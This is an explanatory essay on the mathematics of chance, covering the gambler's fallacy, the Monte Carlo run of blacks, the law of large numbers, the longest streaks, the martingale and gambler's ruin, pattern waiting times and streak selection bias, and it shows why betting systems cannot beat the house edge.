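# Why Games of Chance Mislead Intuition: Streaks, Balance and the Mathematics of Randomness

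## The gambler's fallacy, the hot hand and what independence means

The gambler's fallacy is the expectation that a streak of independent outcomes will end because it has already lasted some time. A streak, or run, is an unbroken series of the same outcome, such as four heads in a row. Two events are independent when the outcome of one does not change the probability of the other, as with successive tosses of a coin or spins of a roulette wheel. People who watch such games often feel that a colour or number that has not come up for a while is due, and some bet on it. The mistake is old, but psychologists still disagree about its cause.

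The gambler's fallacy is also called the Monte Carlo fallacy, after a night at the casino there. On 18 August 1913, the story goes, black came up twenty-six times in a row at roulette. From about the fifteenth black, players rushed to bet on red in a near panic, doubling and tripling their stakes as the run went on. After the twentieth, they thought the chance of another black was less than one in a million. The casino won some millions of francs.

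The best source for this is a popular book published forty-six years later, Darrell Huff and Irving Geis's *How to Take a Chance* (1959). The passage appears in Fallacy Files' *The Gambler's Fallacy*, an entry in an online catalogue of logical errors, and it includes no table number, witness or reference to a casino record. Evidence from 1913 itself is thin. The principality's weekly paper, the Journal de Monaco (1913), came out eight days after the supposed run and doesn't mention roulette, but this is weak evidence against the story because the issue has no gaming news of any kind.

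A better check may be the *Revue de Monte Carlo*, a weekly that printed the results of the casino's wheels spin by spin, according to the newspaper writer Gonioravk in *Tossing the Coin* (1925). A copy from the right week of 1913 could settle the matter if it covered the right table.

The details vary between retellings. In Owen's *The Monte Carlo fallacy* (2011), the rush to bet on red begins after the tenth black, and *Mathematicians Of The Day*, a MacTutor calendar from the University of St Andrews, says the casino "supposedly" made a fortune. The date and the twenty-six blacks are the same in every version, as they would be if they all came from one account. The run may well have happened, but it serves better as an illustration than as data, and the mathematics does not depend on it.

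### A wheel with one zero

The Monte Carlo wheel has 37 pockets: 18 red, 18 black and a single zero, which is neither colour. If the ball is equally likely to land in any pocket, red and black each have a probability of 18/37 on every spin, or about 48.6 per cent, and zero has a probability of 1/37.

Independence adds the claim that these figures hold whatever the earlier results were. In symbols, events A and B are independent when P(A | B) = P(A), where P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B has happened. If A is "red on the next spin" and B is "black on each of the last fifteen spins", then P(A | B) on an ordinary wheel is 18/37, the same as after one black, after twenty-six, or on the first spin.

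The players' "not a chance in a million" is a fairly good answer to a different question: how likely are twenty-one blacks in a row, before the first spin? That probability is (18/37)²¹, or about 1 in 3.7 million. But twenty blacks had already happened, and they accounted for almost all of the improbability. The probability of a twenty-first, given those twenty, is (18/37)²¹ divided by (18/37)²⁰, which is 18/37.

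*The Every-Day Fallacies of Gamblers*, published in The Spectator in 1873, makes the same point in plain prose. Finding a sovereign in the street two days running is much less likely than finding one on a single day. Once the first coin has turned up, however, its share of the improbability is "already surmounted", and only the ordinary chance of finding the second remains. The writer had known men who lost something valuable on a walk and went out the next day with an easy mind, as though the loss had insured them against another.

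A reader's letter about his betting system for Monaco prompted the article. He noted the last eight results on a card and then bet on the opposite of each in turn, so that red, black, black became black, red, red. Any particular order of eight even chances has probability 1 in 256, which the reader took as a reason to bet against the same order coming up again. But the opposite order he was backing has the same probability. The writer imagined a newcomer who had seen none of the earlier results. He thought it absurd that the newcomer would be more likely to lose on red just because he had no card telling him to back black.

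It is absurd to think that a newcomer to a wheel is worse off than someone who has watched the earlier spins, but this argument assumes that spins are independent, so it cannot prove that they are. In a card game without reshuffling, a newcomer is worse off than someone who has kept track. After one ace has left a full pack, the chance that the next card is an ace drops from 4/52 to 3/51, and a player who missed the first card has no way to know this. Each card dealt changes what can be dealt next, while a spin leaves the wheel unchanged.

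After fifteen blacks, red is as good a bet as black, because the two win equally often. The Monte Carlo players wrongly thought red was safer than usual, and this mistake cost them money because it led them to raise their stakes.

### Two opposite beliefs about one streak

Some gamblers draw the opposite conclusion from a run. They hold the hot-hand belief, expecting a streak of successes to continue because it has already lasted some time. The name comes from basketball, where "hot hand" describes a player who has made several shots in a row. The word "belief" leaves open whether players do have such spells, a question about skill that a later section takes up.

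Suppose a roulette wheel has just landed on black six times in a row. Someone who commits the gambler's fallacy now thinks the chance of red is above 18/37 and the chance of black is below it. Someone who applies the hot-hand belief to roulette thinks the opposite and bets on black. If the spins are independent, both are wrong, because red and black each still have an 18/37 chance.

Yet the same person can believe both that a streak is due to end and that it will continue. The writer in The Spectator observed that gamblers who usually expect a reversal will also, when a number has come up two or three times, suspect fortune of "having taken a caprice in its favour" and bet on it once or twice more. This makes it hard to explain either belief simply.

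They do differ when there is doubt about the device. David Ventimiglia, a reader of Fallacy Files, objected that nobody can be certain a wheel is fair, so a very improbable run might be a reason to think it is not. The reply conceded that no physical device is perfectly fair, but the fallacy needs only one that is close enough. In the rare cases where a run does suggest a faulty device, the sensible bet is that the run will continue. Fallacy Files gives the example of a player who studied the wheels at Monte Carlo in the nineteenth century, found one that seemed to favour certain numbers, and made a small fortune by betting on them until the casino switched the wheels around at night.

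After a run of heads, doubt about whether a coin is fair should raise the estimated chance of another head. Suppose that one coin in a hundred lands heads 60 per cent of the time and the rest are fair. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses twenty-one heads in a row. The chance that it is one of the loaded coins has risen from 1 per cent to about 32 per cent, and the chance of heads on the next toss from just over 50 per cent to about 53 per cent. To conclude that tails has become more likely, one has to suppose that the tosses are linked and each head makes a following tail more likely.

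Fairness and independence are separate properties, although people often confuse them. Tosses of a loaded coin are as independent as tosses of a fair one. If the probability of heads is 60 per cent on every toss, a streak does not help someone who already knows that figure predict the next toss.

### The law of large numbers

Many people who say that red is due would cite the law of large numbers, a real theorem which states that the share of an outcome approaches its probability as independent trials accumulate. Roulette records fit the theorem well. *Monaco Mathematics* (Wanganui Chronicle, 1927) gives the results of one week's play at a Monte Carlo table, where 4,510 spins produced 2,201 blacks, 2,197 reds and 112 zeros. Black came up 48.8 per cent of the time and red 48.7, against an expected 48.6 for each.

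Short stretches can be much less balanced than long ones. In the records that Gonioravk examined, the first twenty spins of one Monday gave fourteen reds and six blacks, or 70 per cent red, while the weekly totals were 2,326 reds and 2,308 blacks.

Red's share can move back towards a half without black catching up. Suppose that, after those fourteen reds and six blacks, the next thousand spins split evenly, 500 each, leaving zeros aside. Red now has 514 and black 506. Red's share has fallen from 70 per cent to 50.4 because a gap of eight is small beside a thousand more spins, but black is still eight behind. So the law does not imply that a deficit is ever made up, and the gap between the two counts tends to grow with time even as the shares draw together.

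Gonioravk took the even weekly totals as some evidence for a "law of averages controlling the wheels", though one that gamblers could not make work in a convenient order. But nothing steers individual spins towards balance, and the evenness appears only in totals over thousands of spins.

The same misreading, applied to money, becomes the hope that luck evens out for anyone who plays long enough. Fallacy Files reproduces parts of a 2008 United States Tax Court decision about a man who had won some 26.7 million dollars in the California lottery and later spent about twenty days a month at casino slot machines. A psychologist testified that pathological gamblers take the fallacy to a delusional level and believe that, with enough play, they will win back everything and more. But when the odds favour the house, the law of large numbers implies that the longer someone plays, the closer their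 average result comes to the expected loss. At single-zero roulette, if zero simply loses, the expected loss on a colour bet is 1/37 of the stake.

### Laplace's account

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon de Laplace described all this in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, which has a chapter on illusions in the estimation of probabilities. *Laplace's theories of cognitive illusions, heuristics, and biases* (Miller and Gelman, 2018) dates the first full version of that chapter to the 1819 edition. Laplace reported that when a number has not come up for a long time in the French lottery, "the mob is eager to bet ...".

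He also had an explanation. Ten heads in a row is very unlikely, and it still surprises people after nine heads have already fallen, so they expect tails on the tenth toss. They judge the last toss by the odds against the whole series, as the players at Monte Carlo would do with their chance in a million. Before the first toss, ten heads and nine heads followed by a tail each have a probability of 1 in 1,024. After nine heads, only those two sequences are still possible, and they are equally likely.

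Laplace explained a second case differently. He had seen men who longed for a son grow anxious on hearing that many boys had been born in the month when their own child was due. They assumed that the numbers of boys and girls must be equal by the end of the month, so the boys already born made a girl more likely. Laplace compared this to drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. If an urn holds ten white balls and ten black ones, drawing a white ball raises the chance of black on the next draw from 10/20 to 10/19. The fathers were reasoning as if births also came from a fixed stock that each boy depleted, but there is no such stock.

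Laplace also recorded what he called the contrary illusion, in which other lottery players looked up the numbers that had come up most often and bet on them. Miller and Gelman point out that he did not try to reconcile the two illusions.

Laplace ran no experiments, so his chapter is good evidence that the error was familiar in his day, but it doesn't show how common it was. In 1761 the mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert, who later sponsored Laplace, argued in print that after three heads in a row tails is more likely than heads. Miller and Gelman think this may be the most compelling evidence for the strength of the fallacy. It is a single case, and d'Alembert was a persistent critic of the probability theory of his time, but it does show that people with mathematical training can make the error too.

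Modern explanations of the gambler's fallacy fall into three main groups. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman traced it to a false belief that even a short series should show the same proportions as the process behind it, which leads people to expect a tail after a run of heads. Other researchers think the intuition accurately reflects limited experience, because people only ever see short stretches of outcomes, and in those a streak that breaks turns up sooner, on average, than one that continues. The third explanation is rational learning under uncertainty. Someone who cannot be sure that outcomes are independent may come to expect reversals by weighing the alternatives sensibly.

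## What independent chances really do: streaks, balance and betting systems

People who expect a streak to break may believe that luck evens out, that a long streak is a sign of something wrong, or that the right way of staking can turn a streak into profit. Anyone can check these beliefs by calculation because they are about independent trials. A fair coin is the easiest case to start with, and most of the reasoning also applies to roulette.

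### The gap between heads and tails

Suppose a fair coin has landed heads ten times in a row and someone tosses it another 990 times. Those 990 tosses produce 495 heads on average, so the expected total is 505 heads and 495 tails. As with the fourteen reds and six blacks at Monte Carlo, the expected excess stays the same but becomes a smaller share of the total.

In any one sequence, the gap between heads and tails rises and falls, but it tends to grow. If d is the number of heads minus the number of tails, the next toss makes it d + 1 or d − 1 with equal chances. Its square becomes d² + 2d + 1 or d² − 2d + 1, which average d² + 1. The mean squared gap therefore grows by one per toss and equals n after n tosses, which makes √n a natural measure of the gap. According to *Simple Random Walk* (Border, 2021), a set of Caltech lecture notes, the gap divided by √n follows the standard normal curve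 for large n. A value drawn from that curve is on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, away from zero, so the average size of the gap is about √(2n/π).

| Tosses | Average gap between heads and tails | Average distance of the share of heads from 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 25 | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 798 | 0.04 points |

The last column is the gap divided by twice the number of tosses. It shrinks because the number of tosses grows faster than its square root.

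John Kerrich, a mathematics lecturer, tossed a coin 10,000 times while interned in Denmark during the Second World War. Prof Matt's *Nazis, oto-laryngologists, the King of Belgium and dinosaurs* gives his results. The first hundred tosses produced 44 heads, so tails led by 12. After 10,000 tosses there were 5,067 heads, so heads led by 134. The gap between heads and tails had grown elevenfold, while the share of heads had moved closer to half, from 44 per cent to 50.7.

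According to a UC Santa Cruz lecture, as a coin is tossed more times, the number of heads becomes less likely to be close to half the total, but the percentage of heads becomes more likely to be close to 50. The probability of an exactly even split is about 8 per cent after 100 tosses and 0.8 per cent after 10,000.

Even the percentage of heads approaches 50 more slowly than most people would guess. In *The Mathematical Anatomy of the Gambler's Fallacy*, an article in the magazine Chance, the mathematics tutor Steven Tijms reports asking the members of his choir how many tosses it takes for the shares of heads and tails to come reasonably close to 50 per cent. Most suggested several dozen. If "close" means between 48 and 52 per cent heads, 100 tosses produce a close result only 38 per cent of the time. It takes about 2,500 tosses to do so 95 per cent of the time.

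### Who stays ahead

Two people repeatedly toss a fair coin, and the loser of each toss pays the winner one unit. The most likely result is that one player leads from beginning to end. Most people expect something close to the least likely result, in which each player leads for half of the game.

Let u(2k) be the probability that the players are level after 2k tosses, which is the number of ways to choose k heads from 2k tosses, divided by 2²ᵏ. In a game of 2n tosses, the probability that a given player is ahead for exactly 2k of them is u(2k) × u(2n − 2k), if a tie counts for whoever was ahead just before it. For 20 tosses, *A random journey through the math of gambling* (Bartesaghi, 2023) gives a 17.6 per cent chance that a given player leads throughout. The chance that either player does so is therefore 35 per cent, while the chance that each leads for ten tosses is 6.1 per cent.

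In long games, the probability that a given player leads for no more than a fraction x of the time approaches (2/π) × arcsin √x, a result called the arcsine law. Bartesaghi applies it to a year-long game with many tosses a day. In half of such games, the less lucky player leads for at most 53 days, and in one in twenty, for at most thirteen and a half hours.

Ties are also rarer than intuition suggests. In about half of all games, the players are never level in the second half, whether the game lasts a hundred tosses or a million. The probability that the last tie comes at toss 2k is again u(2k) × u(2n − 2k). This product stays the same when k and n − k are swapped, so the last tie is as likely to fall early as late. *An elementary derivation of first and last return times of 1D random walks* (2015) reproduces a passage in which the mathematician William Feller called the results "startling"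 and contrasted them with the widespread belief in "a so-called law of averages".

In a fair coin-tossing game that never stops, a losing player will get level again with probability 1. But Border proves that the average wait for a tie is infinite. Half of all first ties come on the second toss, but very long waits are likely enough to make the average infinite. A player would need unlimited time and credit to rely on getting level, and at a roulette table, where the odds are worse than even, it is no longer certain.

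### How long a streak is normal

The chance that five particular tosses all match is 1/16, or about 6 per cent, because each of the last four has a 1/2 chance of matching the first. People who find a streak of five suspicious are probably thinking of a figure like this. But 100 tosses contain 96 places where a streak of five can begin. The five-toss sequences starting at those places overlap, so multiplying their probabilities together as if they were independent gives the wrong chance of a streak somewhere in the 100 tosses.

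A recursion gives the right one. Let f(n) be the probability that n tosses contain no streak of five or more. Any such sequence begins with a streak of exactly one, two, three or four, and those openings have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Once the opening streak ends, the remaining tosses must also avoid a streak of five. So, for n of five or more:

f(n) = ½ f(n − 1) + ¼ f(n − 2) + ⅛ f(n − 3) + 1⁄16 f(n − 4)

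Fewer than five tosses cannot contain a streak of five, so f(1) to f(4) are all 1. Then f(5) is 15/16 and f(6) is 29/32. The values fall to 0.78 at ten tosses, 0.54 at twenty, 0.18 at fifty and 0.028 at a hundred. Each extra toss multiplies the probability of avoiding such a streak by about 0.964. The chance that 100 tosses contain a streak of five or more is 1 − 0.028, or about 97 per cent.

The Chance article reaches the same figure with a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another in one toss. The states are the lengths of the current streak, from zero to five. From a streak of one to four, the next toss either extends the streak or sends it back to one, each with probability 1/2, and a sequence that has reached five stays there. Raising the matrix to the 100th power gives the probability of having reached five within 100 tosses.

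| Streak length, in 100 tosses | Chance of such a streak of heads or of tails | Chance of such a streak of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 97% | 81% |
| 6 or more | 81% | 55% |
| 7 or more | 54% | 32% |
| 8 or more | 32% | 16% |

The middle column comes from the Chance article and the right-hand one from Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Consecutive Heads or Tails*. Each figure on the right nearly matches the one a row lower in the middle. An article in Math Horizons (1994) explains why. Each toss after the first can be marked S if it is the same as the one before it and D if it is different. With a fair coin, the S's and D's are also like independent tosses, and a streak of six heads or six tails is five S's in a row. According to the same article, 63 per cent of 250-toss sequences contain a streak of eight or more.

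The longest streak in n tosses is roughly the base-2 logarithm of n, which is about seven for 100 tosses and thirteen for 10,000. Doubling the number of tosses lengthens it by only about one. Because streaks grow so slowly, they don't stop the shares of heads and tails from settling. A streak of thirteen hardly affects a total of 10,000.

Koh (2020), in *The Distribution Function of the Longest Head Run*, traces mathematicians' interest in the longest streak to a teaching experiment that the Hungarian researcher T. Varga ran with secondary school pupils. Paul Erdős and Pál Révész published a result on the problem in 1975. Koh gives an explicit formula for the distribution of the longest streak, which earlier methods could compute only recursively.

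When people make up a sequence of 100 coin tosses, they usually avoid streaks of five or more. Fewer than three in a hundred real sequences have no streak that long, so a sequence without one is more likely to be made up than a sequence with one.

Whether a long streak is suspicious depends on how many chances it had to occur. The twenty-six blacks reported from Monte Carlo had a probability of about 1 in 137 million in any given twenty-six spins. The Wanganui Chronicle recorded 4,510 spins a week at one table. At that rate, a single wheel would produce a run of at least twenty-six of one colour about once in 570 years, and a hundred such wheels would produce one about every six years. It is therefore not surprising that such a run has happened somewhere in the world's casinos, though it would astonish a player who sat down to one.

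### Doubling the stake on red

In the best-known betting system, the martingale, the player starts with one unit on red and keeps betting on red, doubling the stake after each loss. The round ends with the first win, which recovers all the losses plus one unit. After three losses, for example, the player is down 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units, and the fourth stake is 8.

A player can keep doubling only while they can cover the next bet and the table limit allows it. Ethier and Stefanello (2025), in *Long-term behavior of casino games*, give the betting limits at a casino in Nice in 1966 as 5 and 2,600 francs. A player who started with a 5-franc bet and kept doubling could make ten bets, the last of them 2,560 francs.

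On a single-zero wheel a bet on red loses with probability 19/37, if zero counts as an ordinary loss. Ten losses in a row have probability (19/37)¹⁰, or about 0.13 per cent, and they cost 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 units. Otherwise the player wins one unit. The average result of a round is:

1 × (1 − (19/37)¹⁰) − 1,023 × (19/37)¹⁰ = 1 − 1,024 × (19/37)¹⁰ ≈ −0.31

In 784 rounds, the player can expect about 783 wins of one unit and one loss of 1,023 units, for a net loss of about 240.

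The house edge gives the same answer. It is the share of each stake that the casino keeps on average, and for a bet on red it is 19/37 − 18/37 = 1/37, or 2.7 per cent. The player always makes the first bet, makes the second with probability 19/37, the third with probability (19/37)², and so on. The average total stake in a round of up to ten bets is therefore 1 + 2 × (19/37) + 4 × (19/37)² + … + 512 × (19/37)⁹, or 11.3 units, and the average loss is 1/37 of that, or 0.31 units. A fair coin has no house edge, so the average result would be exactly zero. Doubling only changes how the losses are distributed, replacing many small ones with a rare large one.

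This makes the system look better in use than it is. Someone who plays a hundred rounds has an 88 per cent chance of winning them all and leaving with a hundred units. That player will naturally feel that the system works, and may blame the one disastrous evening on bad luck.

With no table limit and unlimited money, the player would be certain to win one unit in every round. The argument from the edge would not apply, because the average total stake would be infinite. No casino or gambler meets those conditions.

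### Gambler's ruin

A more cautious player might bet one unit at a time and stop after reaching a target. The gambler's ruin problem is to find the probability that such a player reaches the target before going broke. LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin*, a chapter in an open online textbook, solves it with a recurrence.

Let p be the probability of winning each bet and q = 1 − p the probability of losing it. Let h(k) be the probability of reaching a target of M units from a current holding of k. After one bet the player has k + 1 units or k − 1, so:

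h(k) = p × h(k + 1) + q × h(k − 1)

Since p + q = 1, this rearranges to h(k + 1) − h(k) = (q/p) × (h(k) − h(k − 1)). In words, each extra unit in hand raises the chance of success by q/p times as much as the unit before it did. The chance is 0 with nothing in hand and 1 at the target, so all the steps must add up to 1. Adding up the first z of them gives the chance for a player who starts with z units:

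h(z) = ((q/p)ᶻ − 1) / ((q/p)ᴹ − 1)

When p and q are equal, every step has the same size and the chance is simply z/M.

In a fair game, someone who starts with 100 units has a 1/2 chance of reaching 200, and someone with 500 has a 5/6 chance of reaching 600. Meyer (2013) uses both as benchmarks in *Gambler's Ruin*, a set of MIT lecture slides. For bets on red at single-zero roulette, q/p is 19/18, and both chances fall to about 0.45 per cent. The second player's larger starting fund hardly helps, because that player still has to win a net 100 units against the same odds.

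The odds on each spin are only slightly worse than even, but the losses add up over many spins. By Bartesaghi's formula for the average length of the game, a player trying to turn 100 units into 200 by betting one unit at a time will play about 3,670 spins. The house keeps an average of one thirty-seventh of the money staked, which here is 99 units, nearly the whole starting fund. A player who instead put all 100 units on red in a single spin would double them 48.6 per cent of the time, so betting one unit at a time is much worse for this goal.

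The formula also gives the chance that a losing player ever gets level, if the possible losses are allowed to grow without limit. A roulette player who is ten units down, bets one unit at a time and has unlimited credit has a probability of (18/19)¹⁰, or 58 per cent, of doing so. For a player 100 units down, the probability is less than half of 1 per cent.

A casino's profit at roulette comes from the zeros on the wheel, not from having more money than its players. A player who keeps betting in a fair game against an opponent with unlimited money will go broke with probability 1. One of the LibreTexts exercises quotes a casino owner who thought he could remove the zeros and still make plenty, because customers would keep playing until they had lost everything. But on a fair wheel, a player who starts with 100 units and aims for 1,000 has a 90% chance of losing the 100 and a 10% chance of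 winning 900, so the casino would ruin most such players and still make no profit on average.

### Casino systems over the long run

Ethier and Stefanello prove that no betting system, including doubling, overcomes the house edge in the long run under conditions that any real casino meets. If bets stay below some maximum and the average stake does not shrink towards zero, the player's total profit divided by the total amount staked approaches minus the house edge. At single-zero roulette that limit is −1/37, however the player varies the stakes in response to earlier results or spreads them over the table.

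The proof relies on the fact that, whatever the history, the expected profit on the next spin is −1/37 of the stake. The actual profit differs from this by a chance error that averages zero, given all past results. A version of the law of large numbers that allows stakes to depend on past results then shows that these errors become negligible relative to the total staked. So someone who waits for five blacks before betting on red will lose the same average fraction of the money staked as someone who bets on every spin.

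Some casinos use a rule called *partage*, which returns half the stake on red, black or another even chance when zero comes up. This cuts the house edge on those bets to 1/74. A player who mixes them with bets on single numbers will, in the long run, lose between 1/74 and 1/37 of the total staked.

Ethier and Stefanello test their result on a famous story. Norman Leigh's *Thirteen against the Bank* (1976), which its publisher presented as fact, describes how thirteen English men and women won 800,000 francs in eight days at the Casino Municipale in Nice in 1966, before the casino barred them. They used the reverse Labouchere, which raises stakes after wins and so suits a believer in the hot hand, unlike doubling, which suits someone who thinks that red is due.

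Each player keeps a list of numbers, starting with 1, 2, 3, 4, and stakes the sum of the first and last. After a win the player adds the amount won to the end of the list, and after a loss crosses off both end numbers. The first stake is 5 francs. A win makes the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the next stake 6 francs. A loss then leaves 2, 3, 4. The player starts again when the list is empty, having lost 10 francs, or when the next stake would exceed the table maximum, having won several thousand. Six members of the team played at a time, one on each of the even chances.

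Ethier and Stefanello simulated a million eight-day sessions with 360 rounds a day. A session produced about 1.5 of the big wins on average and never more than nine, whereas the book reports twenty-seven. The big wins in a session never totalled more than 102,000 francs. On average, the player staked about 413,000 francs per session and lost about 5,600, almost exactly the 1/74 of stakes that the theorem predicts under this casino's rules on zero.

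They also noticed that the 800,000 francs is the sum of the big wins, without subtracting the many losses of 10 francs. They put the probability of twenty-seven or more big wins at less than 1.5 in 10²⁴, using an approximation that they consider plausible but have not proved, and conclude that the book is fiction. The simulation alone is strong enough to support that conclusion. Still, 27 per cent of the simulated sessions ended in profit, so a real team that tried the system for eight days could quite easily have made money and come to believe that the system worked.

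## Waiting times and averages after a streak: true facts that look like the fallacy

Two facts about a fair coin can easily look like proof that a tail is due after heads, but neither makes tails more likely on the next toss. First, four heads in a row take 30 tosses to appear, on average, while three heads followed by a tail take only 16. Second, in a short record of tosses, the share of heads among tosses that immediately follow a head averages less than one half.

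### Why HHHT comes sooner than HHHH

The waiting time of a pattern is the average number of tosses until it first appears. Suppose a streak of heads of some length has a waiting time of w. To get a streak one head longer, a player waits w tosses on average and then tosses again. Half the time this toss is a head and completes the streak. Otherwise it is a tail, and the player has to start again from nothing. The waiting time W of the longer streak is therefore:

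W = w + 1 + ½W, which gives W = 2(w + 1)

Starting from w = 0, the formula gives 2 tosses for H, 6 for HH, 14 for HHH and 30 for HHHH.

To get HHHT, the player also has to get HHH first, which takes an average of 14 tosses. But another head then doesn't set the player back, since the last three tosses are still HHH. The player only has to wait for the next tail, which takes 2 more tosses on average, so the total is 14 + 2 = 16.

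HHHH takes 30 tosses on average and HHHT takes 16 because a miss after three heads does more damage to the first pattern. A player who wants HHHH loses all progress if a tail falls, while a player who wants HHHT loses only one toss if a head falls. Both are equally likely to miss.

Suppose the two players watch the same coin and the one whose pattern appears first wins. Neither can win until HHH has appeared, and the next toss then decides the race, so each wins half the time. HHH takes 14 tosses to appear on average, so the race lasts an average of 15. The difference in waiting times arises only after the race. If HHHT came first, the last toss was a tail, and HHHH is still 30 tosses away on average. If HHHH came first, HHHT appears at the next tail, 2 tosses later on average. The average wait is therefore 15 + ½ × 30 = 30 tosses for HHHH and 15 + ½ × 2 = 16 for HHHT.

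A gambler who has just seen three heads is equally likely to complete HHHH or HHHT on the next toss. The average waits of 30 tosses for HHHH and 16 for HHHT apply to someone who has not yet started tossing.

### Equal numbers, unequal spread

In 20 tosses there are 17 places where a four-toss pattern can begin, and a given pattern has a 1/16 chance at each. Every four-toss pattern therefore appears an average of 17/16 (1.0625) times. Yet HHHH appears at least once in about 48 per cent of 20-toss sequences, and HHHT in about 75 per cent.

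Counting the sequences that lack each pattern gives these percentages. Let a(n) be the number of n-toss sequences without HHHH. Sorting them by how they open, as with the streaks of five earlier, gives for n of four or more:

a(n) = a(n − 1) + a(n − 2) + a(n − 3) + a(n − 4)

Let b(n) be the number without HHHT. Adding a head or a tail to each such sequence of n − 1 tosses gives 2b(n − 1) sequences. The ones to discard are those in which the new toss completes HHHT, and there is one of these for every HHHT-free sequence of n − 4 tosses, so:

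b(n) = 2b(n − 1) − b(n − 4)

The number of toss sequences without HHHH and the number without HHHT both start at 1, 2, 4 and 8 for zero to three tosses. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 tosses, 547,337 lack HHHH and 266,079 lack HHHT.

| Tosses | Average number of appearances of each pattern | Chance of at least one HHHH | Chance of at least one HHHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 6% | 6% |
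| 10 | 0.44 | 25% | 41% |
| 20 | 1.06 | 48% | 75% |
| 50 | 2.94 | 83% | 98% |
| 100 | 6.06 | 97% | over 99.9% |

HHHH and HHHT can appear equally often on average yet differ in their chances of appearing at least once, because appearances of HHHH cluster. A streak of seven heads contains HHHH four times, starting at its first, second, third and fourth tosses. Once HHHH has appeared, it has a 1/2 chance of appearing again on the next toss. HHHT cannot overlap with itself, so it needs at least four more tosses to appear again. Twenty tosses can contain HHHH up to seventeen times but HHHT at most five times. Fewer twenty-toss sequences contain HHHH, but those that do contain it 2.2 times on average, against 1.4 times for HHHT, which exactly offsets the difference. Similarly, passengers wait longer on average when buses arrive in bunches than when the same number of buses are spread evenly over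 the day.

Farmer, Warren and Hahn (2017), in *Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?*, point out that, as a result, someone who bets a dollar that HHHT will appear at least once in 20 tosses will do better, on average, than someone who makes the same bet on HHHH. They note that this sounds close to the gambler's fallacy. But the advantage exists only because the bet pays once, however many times the pattern appears. If it paid a dollar for every appearance, the two patterns would be worth the same, because a head is as likely as a tail after HHH. Hahn and Warren (2009), in *Perceptions of randomness*, built a psychological theory of the fallacy on these facts, which a later section examines.

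### Races that are not fair

HHHH and HHHT are equally likely to appear first because they share their first three tosses. Most pairs of patterns are not equally likely to appear first, and in Penney's game this gives one player an edge. Two players each choose a pattern of three tosses, one after the other, and the player whose pattern appears first wins. *Penney's Game Odds From No-Arbitrage* (2019) explains that whatever the first player chooses, the second can choose a pattern more likely to come first.

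In the version with two-toss patterns, if the first player takes HH, the second should take TH. Once a tail has fallen, the next head completes TH, so HH can come first only if the first two tosses are both heads. The second player wins three times out of four.

The mathematician John Conway found a formula for the odds but gave no proof of it. It uses a number L(X, Y) that measures how far the end of pattern X overlaps the beginning of pattern Y. If the last toss of X matches the first toss of Y, add 1. If the last two tosses of X match the first two of Y, add 2, and for three and four tosses add 4 and 8. The odds that A appears before B are then:

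L(B, B) − L(B, A) to L(A, A) − L(A, B)

With A as HHHH and B as HHHT, L(A, A) is 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15, L(A, B) is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, L(B, B) is 8 and L(B, A) is 0. The odds are therefore 15 − 7 to 8 − 0, or 8 to 8, which agrees with the argument about the next toss. The average waiting time for a pattern X with a fair coin is 2L(X, X) tosses, which is 30 for HHHH and 16 for HHHT.

When two patterns race to appear first, the one with the shorter average waiting time is not always the favourite. *The Penney's Game with Group Action* (2020) gives the example of HTHT, which takes 20 tosses on average, and THTT, which takes 18. By Conway's formula, HTHT still comes first with probability 9/14.

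### Heads after heads in three tosses

Clustering also distorts averages taken from finished records. *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) describes an imaginary researcher, Jack, who tosses a fair coin and writes down the result of every toss that immediately follows a head. He expects half of the results he writes down to be heads. Three tosses can produce eight equally likely sequences.

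| Sequence | Results Jack writes down | Heads among them | Proportion of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | none |
| TTH | 0 | 0 | none |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All eight | 8 | 4 | average of six: 5/12 |

Jack has something to write down in six of the eight sequences, and the proportions of heads for those six add up to 2½. Their average is 2½ divided by 6, or 5/12, which is about 42 per cent. If he instead pools the results from all eight sequences, 4 of the 8 results are heads, exactly one half.

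The two answers differ because averaging the proportions gives each sequence the same weight, however many results it contains. A result that is alone in its sequence has a weight of 1/6, while each result in HHT or HHH has a weight of 1/12. Three of the four heads come from HHT and HHH and so count at half weight, compared with one of the four tails. Heads tend to be in the sequences with two results because Jack writes down a toss only when it follows a head.

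Miller and Sanjurjo call this streak selection bias. In a finite sequence, the proportion of successes after a streak is, on average, lower than the true probability of success. Jack can avoid the bias by tossing until he has written down a fixed number of results. The average proportion of heads is then exactly one half.

For streaks of a single head, the bias resembles Laplace's urn, where each draw removes a ball. Among all sequences of n tosses with h heads, the proportion of heads after a head averages (h − 1)/(n − 1). This is also the chance of drawing a head from an urn containing the n results after one head has been removed. With 50 heads in 100 tosses, it is 49/99. The heads in a finished record have a fixed total, unlike the births in Laplace's example, and a head that Jack uses as his starting point cannot also be the next toss.

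The bias is stronger for longer streaks because streaks overlap. Among the four sequences of four tosses with three heads, HHTH and HTHH each contain HH once, while HHHT and THHH each contain it twice. Giving each sequence equal weight makes a lone HH count twice as much as each HH in a run of three, and any toss that follows a lone HH must be a tail.

### The general proof

Miller and Sanjurjo's theorem applies to any sequence of n ≥ 3 independent trials with the same probability of success p, where 0 < p < 1. For any streak length k from 1 to n − 2, the proportion of successes in a sequence among trials that immediately follow k successes in a row is, on average, less than p. The average is taken over sequences that contain at least one such trial.

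The proof treats the average as a probability. Suppose that Jack finishes his tosses and circles one of the results on his paper at random. Once the results are written down, his chance of circling a head is the proportion of heads among them. Before he starts tossing, his chance is the average of that proportion over everything he might write down. So it is enough to show that this chance is less than one half, or less than p in the general case.

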